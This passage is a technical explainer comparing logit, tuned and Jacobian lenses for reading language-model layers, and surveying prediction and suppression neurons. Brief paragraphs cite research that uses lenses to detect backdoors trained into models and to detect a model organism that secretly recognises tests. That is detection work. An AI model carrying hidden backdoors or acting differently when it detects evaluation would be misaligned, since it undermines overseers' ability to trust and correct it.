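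At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and only a small one on the output. The model was more sensitive than the lens, since erasing even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

The team also tested whether the reading and the output change in the same way. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions and replaced their values with those from a different input. They compared the change in the reading with the change in the output. The two changes were better aligned at later layers, and at every layer the alignment was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Both tests used small models, and agreement on which directions matter doesn't establish what the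 reading means.

### The best possible reading is an average

Setting aside the restriction to affine maps shows what the loss rewards. Take all the contexts that produce the same vector $h$ at layer $\ell$. A lens sees only that vector, so it must give all of them the same reading $q$. Write $\bar p$ for the average of their final distributions. The average loss over these contexts is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(p\,\|\,q)\,\big|\,h\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v \,\Big|\, h\Big] - \sum_v \bar p_v \log_2 q_v.$$

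The first term doesn't depend on the reading, and the second is smallest when $q = \bar p$, so the ideal reading is the average final distribution given the layer's vector.

Two contexts can have the same vector at one position and still lead to different outputs, because later attention heads can bring in information from other positions. Real vectors almost never match exactly, but the same argument applies to contexts whose vectors differ only in ways the probe can't use.

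Suppose two equally common contexts share a vector, and their final distributions over two tokens are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The ideal reading is (0.5, 0.5), which has a loss of 0.53 bits in each context. A reading of (0.9, 0.1) would have no loss in one context and 2.54 bits in the other, or 1.27 on average. The ideal reading has an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 0.47 bits for each final distribution.

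An ideal lens has no vocabulary bias, because its readings, averaged over all contexts, equal the output's own average for every token. The low bias that Belrose and colleagues measured is therefore a sign that training worked, not separate evidence that the layer holds the prediction shown. The betting objection to the logit lens also doesn't apply to an ideal lens. If the ideal reading gives "cold" 50 per cent, the outputs of the contexts that share the vector give it 50 per cent on average, so nobody can use the vector to predict whether the probability will rise or fall.

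### What happens to confidence

Averaging distributions never lowers their average entropy, so an ideal reading is on average less confident than the output. The average gap in entropy equals the remaining loss, which is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits in the two-context example. In a single context, the reading can still be more confident than the output. If three contexts end in (0.9, 0.1) and a fourth in (0.5, 0.5), the shared reading is (0.8, 0.2), which is more confident than the fourth context's output.

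This lack of confidence has a different cause from the one that affects the logit lens. Suppose the last ten layers double every logit in every context, as in the example where "cold" went from 50 to 73 per cent. Just before those layers, the logit lens gives "cold" 50 per cent. An ideal tuned lens gives it 73 per cent, because every context with that vector ends at 73. The tuned lens's readings therefore stay flat through the layers where the model sharpens its prediction. An ideal tuned lens also accounts in advance for any other late processing that depends only on the vector at that position, including suppression.

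The tuned lens still shows the effect of information that reaches the position later. If a late attention head brings in information that identifies which of the two contexts the model is in, the reading moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9). This looks like sharpening on a plot, but it comes from new information about the text. A late rise in tuned-lens confidence is therefore poor evidence for residual sharpening, and a flat line is no evidence against it.

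The calibration of an ideal reading depends on the calibration of the output. If the first token really does occur 90 per cent of the time in one context and 10 per cent in the other, as the output predicts, then it follows the shared vector in half of all cases, which matches the reading. Suppose instead that the token occurs only 70 per cent of the time in the first context, while the output is still right in the second. The reading still gives the token 50 per cent, but it now occurs in 40 per cent of cases. The reading's error of 10 percentage points is the average of the output's errors in the two contexts, which are 20 points and zero.

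Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the output gives its top token 90 per cent in both contexts but that token is correct only 70 per cent of the time in each, each token still follows the shared vector half the time, so the reading is calibrated even though the output is overconfident. Conversely, if the output is calibrated over a whole dataset but too high for some vectors and too low for others, the readings may be miscalibrated. Calibrated readings are guaranteed only if the output is right on average across the contexts that share each vector.

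### What an affine map leaves out

A real tuned lens only approximates this average. Attention weights and neuron activations depend nonlinearly on the residual vector, so the final distribution does too, and in general no single matrix and constant can reproduce it. The remaining loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D(p\,\|\,\bar p_\ell)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p_\ell\,\|\,q_\ell)\big].$$

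The KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's output is the sum of two parts. The first measures how much of the output the layer's vector doesn't determine, and the second measures how far the actual lens falls short of the ideal one. Computing the divergence gives only the sum, so a high value at layer 10 could mean that the vector doesn't determine the answer yet, or that it does and the lens can't decode it.

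The affine map can absorb late suppression of the simplest kinds. If the last layers always lower the same tokens, the constant $b_\ell$ can lower them in advance. If they lower a token in proportion to some direction in the vector, the matrix can do that. Suppression that switches on only under a combination of conditions is harder. Say the late layers lower a token's logit by 2 when two features are both present, and otherwise leave it alone. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear fit to these changes by least squares is:

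| Features present | Actual change in the logit | Affine fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +0.5 |
| Only one | 0 | −0.5 |
| Both | −2 | −1.5 |

The map applies some suppression in contexts where none takes place and too little in contexts where it does. The average change over the four cases is −0.5 in both columns, so averages over a dataset can look right even when individual readings are wrong.

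*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes the same limitation for attention heads. It uses tuned-lens matrices to score how strongly a head's output supports the answer. A head scores low with either lens if its output favours the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a related gap in full predictions, where the tuned lens detected answers at earlier layers than the logit lens, but nonlinear detection still did better.

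### Does the lens skip ahead?

The main objection to the tuned lens is that it shows the model's eventual answer when a researcher wants to know what the layer is computing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call its training objective correlational rather than causal. They found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts where the model has to work something out without writing it down. They consider it less useful for inspecting internal computation than the logit lens or their Jacobian lens, which decodes a layer by its average effect on the output.

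A prompt might ask for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. A middle layer might represent "France" and the fact that the question is about a currency, and later layers might then look up "euro". The tuned lens can predict "euro" from the middle layer, before that lookup happens. Its matrix can turn the "France" part of the vector into higher logits for French things in general, and the "currency" part into higher logits for currencies. "Euro" is raised by both, so it gets the highest logit. The reading is a good forecast of the model's output, but "France" doesn't appear in it, and "euro" comes from the lens's matrix rather than from anything the model has looked up by that layer.

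The 2023 causal tests don't rule this out. Erasing the "France" direction would remove "euro" from both the lens's reading and the model's output, so the lens would pass the tests.

The reply to this objection is that the tuned lens was built to forecast the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise describes the logit and tuned lenses as estimates of the token the model is likely to predict next, and the Jacobian lens as a way to see how a representation influences outputs. I think the objection and the reply are compatible.

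The tuned lens is useful for studying how early the output becomes predictable, but it is a poor guide to the model's intermediate steps. If the lens gives "euro" at layer 20, a report should say only that the vector at that layer is enough to predict "euro", because the model may not have computed it yet.

The tuned lens also can't predict the final output from information that a layer's vector doesn't yet contain. Belrose and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which the prompt contained worked examples with wrong answers. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy read through the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. A lens that reproduced the final output at every layer would have been at chance throughout. The early vectors probably resembled those from ordinary text, where the right answer usually follows, with the wrong examples taking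 effect only in later layers.

The tuned lens's forecast can point to the wrong layer for an intervention. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* compares the two lenses as guides to where to add a steering vector, a direction added to the residual stream to change the model's output. On Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens identified the best layer or one nearly as good for four of five families of questions, and the tuned lens for only one. For analogies, the tuned lens pointed to layer 21, where steering had 8 per cent of the effect it had at layer 24, the best layer. Skipping ahead can't fully explain these errors. It would explain a choice that is too early, but for arithmetic the tuned lens pointed to layer 25 when the best was 23.

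### Signs of a badly fitted lens

An ideal reading is an average over the training text, so it depends on how common each context is in that text. In the two-context example, a lens trained on an equal mix gives the first token 50 per cent. On a dataset where the first context is nine times as common as the second, the output gives that token 82 per cent on average, so the lens looks underconfident even though the model and the vector haven't changed. A simple check is to compare the lens's average probabilities with the output's on the data under study. A large difference suggests that the data has a different mix of contexts from the training text.

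Training the lens on narrow text causes the opposite problem. If every training prompt ends in "true" or "false", the constant $b_\ell$ can put most of the probability on those two words at every layer, and even readings from the earliest layers will look like answers.

Image inputs may be an extreme case of mismatch. *LatentLens* measures how often different lenses give interpretable readings of visual tokens, the vectors through which a language model receives an image. The tuned lens's share of interpretable readings was 1.8 percentage points higher than the logit lens's for one pair of language model and image encoder, and lower for the other three. Developers often don't train such models to predict anything at image positions, in which case the final distribution there is a poor target for a lens.

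An undertrained map stays close to the identity, so its readings resemble those of the logit lens. Early layers are most at risk because their format is furthest from the final layer's. Plotting both lenses' KL divergence from the model's output at each layer, on held-out text, helps to find undertrained maps. If the tuned lens does no better than the logit lens at a layer, or much worse than it does at neighbouring layers, that layer's map probably needs more training. Another check is to try a neighbouring layer's map, which shouldn't beat the layer's own.

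More training doesn't remove every anomaly in a tuned lens's readings. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tuned lenses trained on 100 million tokens removed an anomaly at the final layer of Qwen but left one in Gemma. The paper suggests that Gemma's final layer represents information differently, but the cause could also be a coding error, such as applying the final norm twice or miscounting the layers.

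### When the choice of lens makes little difference

Some studies get much the same result from both lenses. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) study when findings about one model hold for another. At each layer, they measure how well models agree on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and on which sentences of the prompt matter. As a check, they replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses trained on separate questions from the same dataset, and compared the two on 100 held-out prompts. They saw no significant impact from the choice of lens, but they call the check exploratory because it used one random seed, few layers and different training budgets for different models.

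In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a model's answer was correct from features of the lens readings, such as their entropy and the rank of the generated token. They report the probability that the classifier scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. On trivia questions with LLaMA 2 13B, this was 0.847 for the logit lens and 0.846 for the tuned lens. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3 8B, it was 0.798 for the logit lens and 0.770 for the tuned lens. When they trained a separate classifier for each layer, neither lens was consistently better.

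Neither study is a good test of measured confidence, because the two lenses could give very different confidence readings for a layer and still score equally well. Chlenski and colleagues compare models by the squared correlation of their log-odds for "true" over "false", which stays the same if one lens doubles all the log-odds. Liu and colleagues use random forests, which split each feature at a threshold, so a lens whose entropies were all twice as high would do equally well.

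## Reading a layer through its average effect on the output

The Jacobian lens also multiplies a layer's vector by a matrix before decoding it, but the matrix is computed from the model's derivatives rather than trained on its predictions. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it is about to.

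### What the lens differentiates and averages

Suppose we change one entry of $h_{\ell,t}$, the residual vector after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, by a tiny amount and run the remaining layers. The final vector changes at position $t$ and, through attention, at later positions too. The Jacobian $\partial h_{L,t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$ is the matrix of these rates of change, with a row for each entry of the final vector at position $t'$ and a column for each entry of the layer's vector. It varies between prompts because the layers are nonlinear, so the lens uses an average:

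$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian across 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. They reason that the Jacobian for a single prompt reflects both what a vector generally makes the model more likely to output and how the model uses that vector in that prompt. Averaging is meant to keep only the general effect.

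Each prompt takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each entry of the final vector, so a model with a width of 1,600 needs 1,600 backward passes per prompt, usually run in batches. After that, a reading takes one matrix multiplication. The lens doesn't need many prompts. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, as few as 10 prompts were enough for it to beat the logit and tuned lenses at finding intermediate concepts. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) compared the lens's token directions across the layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and found that the pattern from 100 prompts closely resembled the one from 1,000.

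The published code differs slightly from the formula. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that the code sums over the later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because their vectors have unusual statistics. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant doesn't change a reading, since the final norm divides the constant out.

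The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. At a single position, $h_L = h_\ell + u_\ell$, so the Jacobian is

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial u_\ell}{\partial h_\ell}.$$

If neither the late update $u_\ell$ nor any later position depended on $h_\ell$, the Jacobian would reduce to the identity. The Jacobian lens therefore extends the logit lens by including the later layers' average response to $h_\ell$.

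### What it keeps of the late stage

The lens replaces all the later layers with one fixed linear map, so it includes their typical amplification and damping. In the tuned-lens example, the vector has a part of length 3 that affects the logits and a part of length 4 that doesn't. If the late layers typically halve the second part, $J_\ell$ does the same, and the vector's length falls from 5 to about 3.6. Normalization divides by this length, so every logit grows by 39 per cent, and the probability of "cold" in the four-token example rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If the late layers instead double both parts, the logits don't change.

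The lens leaves out anything the late layers add regardless of the input, because the derivative of a constant is zero. It has no counterpart to the tuned lens's bias term $b_\ell$, so if the last layers always lower the logits of the same few tokens by the same amounts, the lens will give those tokens too much probability, as the logit lens does.

It also handles conditional suppression poorly. Suppose a late neuron looks for a pattern in the vector, switches on when the match exceeds 3, and lowers one token's logit by the excess. In nine contexts out of ten the match is 0, and in the tenth it is 5. The derivative is −1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so its average is −0.1. Ignoring the norm, the lenses would treat the token as follows:

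| Match | Share of contexts | Actual change in the logit | Jacobian lens | Best affine fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10% | −2 | −0.5 | −2 |

The tuned lens, a trained affine map, can reproduce this suppression completely, while the Jacobian lens applies only a quarter of it. The tuned lens doesn't always do this well, as the earlier example with two features showed, but it fits the size of the change and not just its slope.

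*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best least-squares fit to the output if the layer's vectors follow a Gaussian distribution. In the table, the match takes only two values, which is far from Gaussian, so the slopes differ (−0.1 and −0.4). In the paper's experiments on Qwen3-8B, the errors from nonlinearity and from non-Gaussian vectors were both smaller in layers closer to the output. The slope is therefore most trustworthy in the late layers, but the lens still leaves out the constant that the least-squares fit includes.

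The lens may leave out the last layer. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues differentiate the vector that enters the last layer rather than the one that leaves it, because including that layer sometimes added noisy artefacts to the readings. They suggest that the last layer may be heavily specialised for calibrating next-token predictions and contain less semantic content. That fits with residual sharpening, but they don't test the explanation. Anyone comparing readings from two studies should check which vector each study differentiated.

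#### Why its probabilities are not confidence

A Jacobian-lens reading mixes the next token with tokens the model might produce much later, so it isn't a forecast of the next token, even though it adds up to one like any softmax output. It averages over pairs of a position with itself or a later one. A prompt of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs, and only the 128 that pair a position with itself concern the prediction at the position being read. Those 128 count for more than their number suggests, since Yan and colleagues found that a small share of pairs carries most of the total squared size of the Jacobians, and that pairs of a position with itself are especially prominent in later layers.

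*Silent Alarm* (2026), a study of how models recognise danger, warns against reading the lens's distribution as a next-token prediction and uses only its top 100 tokens. If the lens gives "Mars" 60 per cent at a middle layer on a question about the colour of a planet, the model may still give "Mars" almost no chance of being the next word, and the 60 per cent doesn't measure the model's confidence in anything. Scoring such readings against the correct next token would wrongly treat them as next-token predictions and make the layer look badly overconfident.

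### Where in the stack the readings are informative

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100. They found readings with persistent, abstract content between about 38 and 92 per cent. Below that range the readings are mostly noise, perhaps because the early layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or because the lens can't decode what they hold.

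They describe the layers above the range as "motor" layers, which drive the coming output instead of holding intermediate results. In these layers, the lens's top tokens match the model's next token much more often and persist less from one position to the next, and the logits become less concentrated on a few extreme values. This last change is compatible with sharpening because the measure they used, excess kurtosis, doesn't depend on scale. Doubling every logit would raise confidence and leave the kurtosis unchanged.

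One of their prompts asks the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". At the token "ook", the lens's top token is "orange" across a range of layers, then "edly" in the last few. This switch isn't necessarily a late change of answer, which would count against residual sharpening. The lens wasn't measuring the next-token prediction in the earlier layers, so "edly" may already have led that prediction. Only a lens that estimates the next token can determine whether it did.

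The boundaries are approximate, because the sampled layers are about four percentage points apart and the authors acknowledge that they drew the upper boundary somewhat after the fact, without a principled definition of a motor layer. The range may also not carry over to other models. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) chose layers for four open models by checking where the lens could find a known concept on development data. These layers were at roughly 72 to 94 per cent of depth in Qwen3.5-4B but 53 to 72 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. The two ranges aren't estimates of the same boundaries, since the selection rules differed between models and sometimes required the Jacobian lens to beat the logit lens. The difference is still a reason to check the Sonnet 4.5 range before applying it to another model.

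### How it compares with the other lenses

For their main comparison, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that is neither in the prompt nor the predicted next token. They counted how often each lens ranked the concept among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, for various $k$. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and associations, and substantial on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost none of the concepts on associations and poetry, where the next token at the position read is an uninformative full stop or line break.

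This test favors the Jacobian lens. The tuned lens estimates the next token, and the concept is never the next token. A lens that gives the same token at every layer also has fewer chances to show the concept than one whose readings change with depth. Intervention tests give stronger evidence. Each lens assigns every token a direction in the residual stream, which for the Jacobian lens is a row of $W_U J_\ell$. On the two-step questions, erasing the concept's direction changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, when the direction came from the Jacobian lens as when it came from either of the other lenses.

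Another experiment exchanged two concepts by swapping the amounts of their directions in the vector. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps gave the intended new answer in 70 per cent of cases on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along the other lenses' directions succeeded much less often.

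The order of the lenses reverses for agreement with the output. The tuned lens was closest to the model's final distribution at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was furthest, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, since they didn't design the lens to predict the output. It is a serious drawback for studying late sharpening, because most of the gap between a Jacobian-lens reading and the output may be unrelated to what the last layers do to the prediction.

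The comparison also showed a weakness of the tuned lens. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and nearly all the difference between its readings and the logit lens's came from the constant $b_\ell$. This constant is the same for every input, so the tuned lens's better predictions there are weak evidence of what those layers have computed.

#### Results from other groups

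The advantage over the logit lens depends on how one counts. Ni and Zou had models answer two-step questions after three scripted peers had all asserted a wrong answer. When a model gave in, they looked for the unspoken intermediate entity behind its original answer. Their score is the share of readings with that entity in the top 100 tokens, minus the share for an unrelated entity:

| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
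|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the Jacobian lens scored a negligible 0.03. In a comparison of ranks without the top-100 threshold, the logit lens also placed the entity above the control, about as well as the Jacobian lens on Qwen3.6-27B and slightly better on Gemma. So on those models the logit lens had detected the entity but ranked it too low for anyone reading the top tokens to notice.

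The two lenses' directions also suit different interventions. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) edited the vectors of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. Adding the logit lens's direction for a chosen word made the last token produce that word from layers 6 to 8 onwards, while adding the Jacobian lens's direction worked only from layers 22 to 30. Another edit replaced one country with another so that the model would name the new country's capital. At layer 20, this succeeded in 73 per cent of cases with the Jacobian lens's directions and 2 per cent with the logit lens's. The cosine between the two directions for a given word was 0.06 at layer 8, nearly a right angle, and 0.79 at layer 33.

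Zahedi and colleagues also found words that the Jacobian lens couldn't read. On antonym and translation prompts, the lens often didn't show a word at its own position until the middle layers. Swapping words along the lens's directions almost never worked, although copying in the whole vector of another word succeeded in 80 to 88 per cent of cases. Words with more dictionary senses ranked lower. The team attributes this to averaging, which keeps only what a word does consistently across contexts.

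Petrowitsch and colleagues used the lens to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model, by decoding the difference between the altered model's weights and the original's. In 10 of 12 settings, the lens gave the target word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did. It rarely improved the word's rank in a list combined over all layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. A refined version, the J++-lens, improved the combined rank in all 12 settings. It averages the Jacobians separately over eight clusters of similar vectors, then combines the averages, weighting each cluster by how well it reveals known intermediate concepts. This still produces one matrix per layer, so the J++-lens, like the original, doesn't adapt to individual inputs.

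#### Dependence on the fitting text and the model

Readings can change with the text used to fit the lens. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese, then applied both to the same vectors from Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses' top tokens differed on every prompt, while those of lenses refitted on text in the same language differed on at most 10 per cent of prompts. On Qwen3.5-9B, the top tokens of English and German lenses differed on up to 87 per cent of prompts.

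The disagreement is partly about wording. When He and colleagues broke the top tokens' scores down into features that several tokens share, the English and German lenses had the same dominant feature for 81 per cent of prompts at one layer. An English top token is therefore weak evidence that a model is working in English. The swap experiments are better evidence. In one, Gurnee and colleagues changed a Chinese answer by swapping English words that describe size. Scores that summarise many readings may be more stable than top tokens. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) computes such a score with the lens, and scores from different fitting texts had rank correlations of 0.964 to 0.990.

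A lens fitted on a base model may also not suit its fine-tuned version, whose later layers have different derivatives. The published lens for Gemma-4-E4B came from the base model, so Ni and Zou refitted it on the instruction-tuned model using 100 text sequences. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept a lens fitted on the base model. They had trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a special symbol when it recognised a test, and tried to predict the symbol from earlier vectors. None of 22 scores based on the lens predicted it reliably. The mismatch between models could be responsible, but ten linear probes also failed, as did a method that questions a copy of the model about its vectors, and all of these were built on the base model too.

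### Choosing a lens

The tuned lens can show how early the output becomes predictable, but interpreting its readings in early layers requires checking how much of each reading comes from the constant alone.

The Jacobian lens is better for finding what the model has computed on the way to an answer. Its token rankings can be informative even where its probabilities are not. It helps to fit the lens on the exact model being studied, look beyond the top token, and test whether the model uses a concept by swapping or erasing it.

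The logit lens is the best starting point for measuring what the last layers do to a prediction, because only its gap from the output splits exactly into the scale term and the direct term. The other lenses' matrices already include some of the late layers' effect. The format of the vectors can change sharply at the final layer, so any gap there needs checking against the tuned lens before it is attributed to sharpening.

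## Finding the neurons that promote, suppress and rescale

Attention heads and MLP neurons produce almost everything that the late layers add to the residual stream. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, its output weights, scaled by its activation. Multiplying the output weights by the unembedding matrix therefore shows which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses, without running the model on any text. Researchers have done this for every neuron in several models to see at what depth promotion and suppression occur. If the residual sharpening hypothesis is right, suppression should be most common in the last few layers.

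### Sorting neurons by their effect on the vocabulary

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues worked out the usual procedure in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). For a neuron with output weights $w_{\text{out}}$, each entry of $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ is the change in one vocabulary token's logit per unit of activation, before the final norm divides by the size of the residual vector. For their counts, the team used the cosine between $w_{\text{out}}$ and each token's row of the unembedding, which removes the effect of both vectors' lengths.

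They then looked at how these effects are distributed over the vocabulary. Write $e_v$ for the effect on token $v$, $\mu$ for the mean effect, $s$ for the standard deviation and $V$ for the number of tokens. Two statistics describe the shape:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \left(\frac{e_v-\mu}{s}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \left(\frac{e_v-\mu}{s}\right)^4.$$

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie far from the mean and the rest lie close to it. Skew is positive if those few tokens are mostly above the mean and negative if they are mostly below. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. High kurtosis indicates a prediction neuron if the skew is positive and a suppression neuron if it is negative.

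Suppose a neuron lowers 10 tokens out of 1,000 by 1 and leaves the rest alone. The mean effect is −0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.0995, so the 10 tokens lie 9.95 standard deviations below the mean and the other 990 lie 0.1 above it. Skew is the average cube of these standardized deviations, 0.01 × (−985) + 0.99 × 0.001, or about −9.8. Kurtosis is their average fourth power, 0.01 × 9,801 plus almost nothing, or about 98.

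The table gives the same statistics for some other invented neurons.

| Effect on 1,000 tokens | Skew | Kurtosis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers 10 by 1 | −9.8 | 98 | Suppression |
| Lowers 10 by 1, random effects of about 0.1 on the rest | −3.4 | 25 | Suppression |
| Raises 10 by 1 | 9.8 | 98 | Prediction |
| Raises 10 by 1, lowers 10 others by 1 | 0 | 50 | Neither |
| Lowers 10 by 1, raises one other by 3 | 6.7 | 255 | Prediction |
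| Raises 500 by 1, lowers 500 by 1 | 0 | 1 | Partition |

Real neurons resemble the second row more than the first, because output weights almost never leave a token's logit exactly unchanged. The label can mislead, as in the fifth row, where the neuron suppresses ten tokens but one strong boost outweighs them in the skew. The last row shows what Gurnee and colleagues call a partition neuron, which splits the vocabulary in two and is recognizable by its high variance.

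In their plots, Gurnee and colleagues separate neurons with a kurtosis above 10 from the rest. They give no minimum for the skew, so only its sign decides between the two labels. Some software subtracts 3 from the kurtosis so that a normal distribution scores zero, and a cut-off of 10 in that software would equal 13 on the scale used here.

A cut-off of 10 is lenient. If a neuron lowers the logits of a share $p$ of the vocabulary by equal amounts and leaves the rest unchanged, its kurtosis is $1/(p(1-p)) - 3$. This stays above 10 until $p$ reaches about 8 per cent, which is about 4,200 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The statistics also don't measure how strong the effects are, so multiplying every effect in the table by 100 would change none of the numbers.

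Many of the neurons the procedure finds are easy to interpret. In one medium-sized GPT-2 model, a prediction neuron raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and a partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that don't.

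### Where these neurons sit

Gurnee and colleagues applied the procedure to five GPT-2 models that differ only in their random starting weights. Each has 24 layers and 98,304 neurons. In all five, prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle layer onwards. At the very end, suppression neurons suddenly become much more numerous.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, and this alone might have produced the pattern. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and got largely the same result. Geva and colleagues had described MLP layers as building predictions by promoting concepts. Gurnee and colleagues revise this for late layers, arguing that these layers first promote tokens and then use suppression to sharpen or calibrate the distribution.

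Lad and colleagues used the same classification to support their proposed stages. In their models, the density of prediction neurons peaks at roughly 85 per cent of depth, or around layer 20 in a 24-layer model. Logit-lens readings approach the output fastest over the layers where this density rises. In the final 10 per cent of layers, prediction neurons become less common and suppression neurons outnumber them, but the readings keep approaching the output, in some models faster than before. Lad and colleagues infer that a different mechanism takes over at the end.

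The density of prediction and suppression neurons varies widely between models. In the strongest models of Microsoft's Phi family, nearly 15 per cent of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25 per cent are suppression neurons. These densities are five to eight times those in GPT-2 and three to seven times those in Pythia. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the later Phi models, and its readings approach the output more slowly. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same number of layers and about the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference between them.

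These comparisons support a link between prediction neurons and how the prediction forms, but they involve only a few models, which also differ in their training data. The densities also depend on the cut-off, and Lad and colleagues refer to the 2024 procedure without stating which cut-off they used.

They also measured the length of the vector that each MLP layer adds to the residual vector. In all 16 models they studied, this length rises towards the end and peaks in the final layers. The residual vector is often longer there too, so an addition of a given size has less effect.

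Copy-suppression attention heads add to the late suppression done by MLPs. They lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared in the text, and counts of neurons don't include them.

In the title of the 2024 paper, "universal" describes a neuron that fires on the same inputs as some neuron in each of several separately trained models. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons are universal. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that zeroing these neurons changed a model's predictions, while zeroing all the others changed them little. This is weak evidence about suppression in the late layers, because the experiment didn't separate neurons by their effect on the vocabulary, and universal neurons in early layers seemed especially important.

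### Looped models

A looped model passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times, so the same neurons act at several depths. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) computed the fraction of prediction and suppression neurons in each layer of several looped models. These fractions tended to vary with depth as they do in ordinary models.

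Most of the looped models in the study end with a coda, a few layers that run only once, and their prediction and suppression neurons tend to be there. This fits the idea that these neurons prepare the output. Ouro, which has no coda, has them inside the repeated block, so they run on every loop.

The 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro has 24 layers and was built to run them four times. By the end of the first loop, its prediction and suppression neurons already push the vector towards a next-token prediction. Blayney and colleagues found that the early layers of later loops partly undo this effect. On multiple-choice questions, logit-lens readings become less accurate at the start of a later loop and then recover.

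A neuron has the same weights, and therefore the same label, in every loop, but its role changes. A suppression neuron near the end of Ouro's block acts directly on the output in the fourth loop, but in the first loop it acts on a vector that another 72 layer applications will change.

If these neurons sharpened whatever prediction they received, each loop might end with a more confident prediction than the one before. Blayney and colleagues saw no meaningful fall in entropy from one loop to the next. For Ouro this is only weak evidence against sharpening, since the early layers of each new loop may undo the previous loop's sharpening.

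### When suppression neurons fire

A neuron's label describes its effect, regardless of when it fires. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons fire far more often when the actual next token is one they suppress. For instance, a neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to fire just before a year.

The model has no access to the next token, so the neuron must be responding to a context in which a year is likely. Gurnee and colleagues think that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. They also found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same kinds of token. They suggest that these neurons work as an ensemble, with partly independent errors, and that their combined output gives a better calibrated estimate of whether a year comes next.

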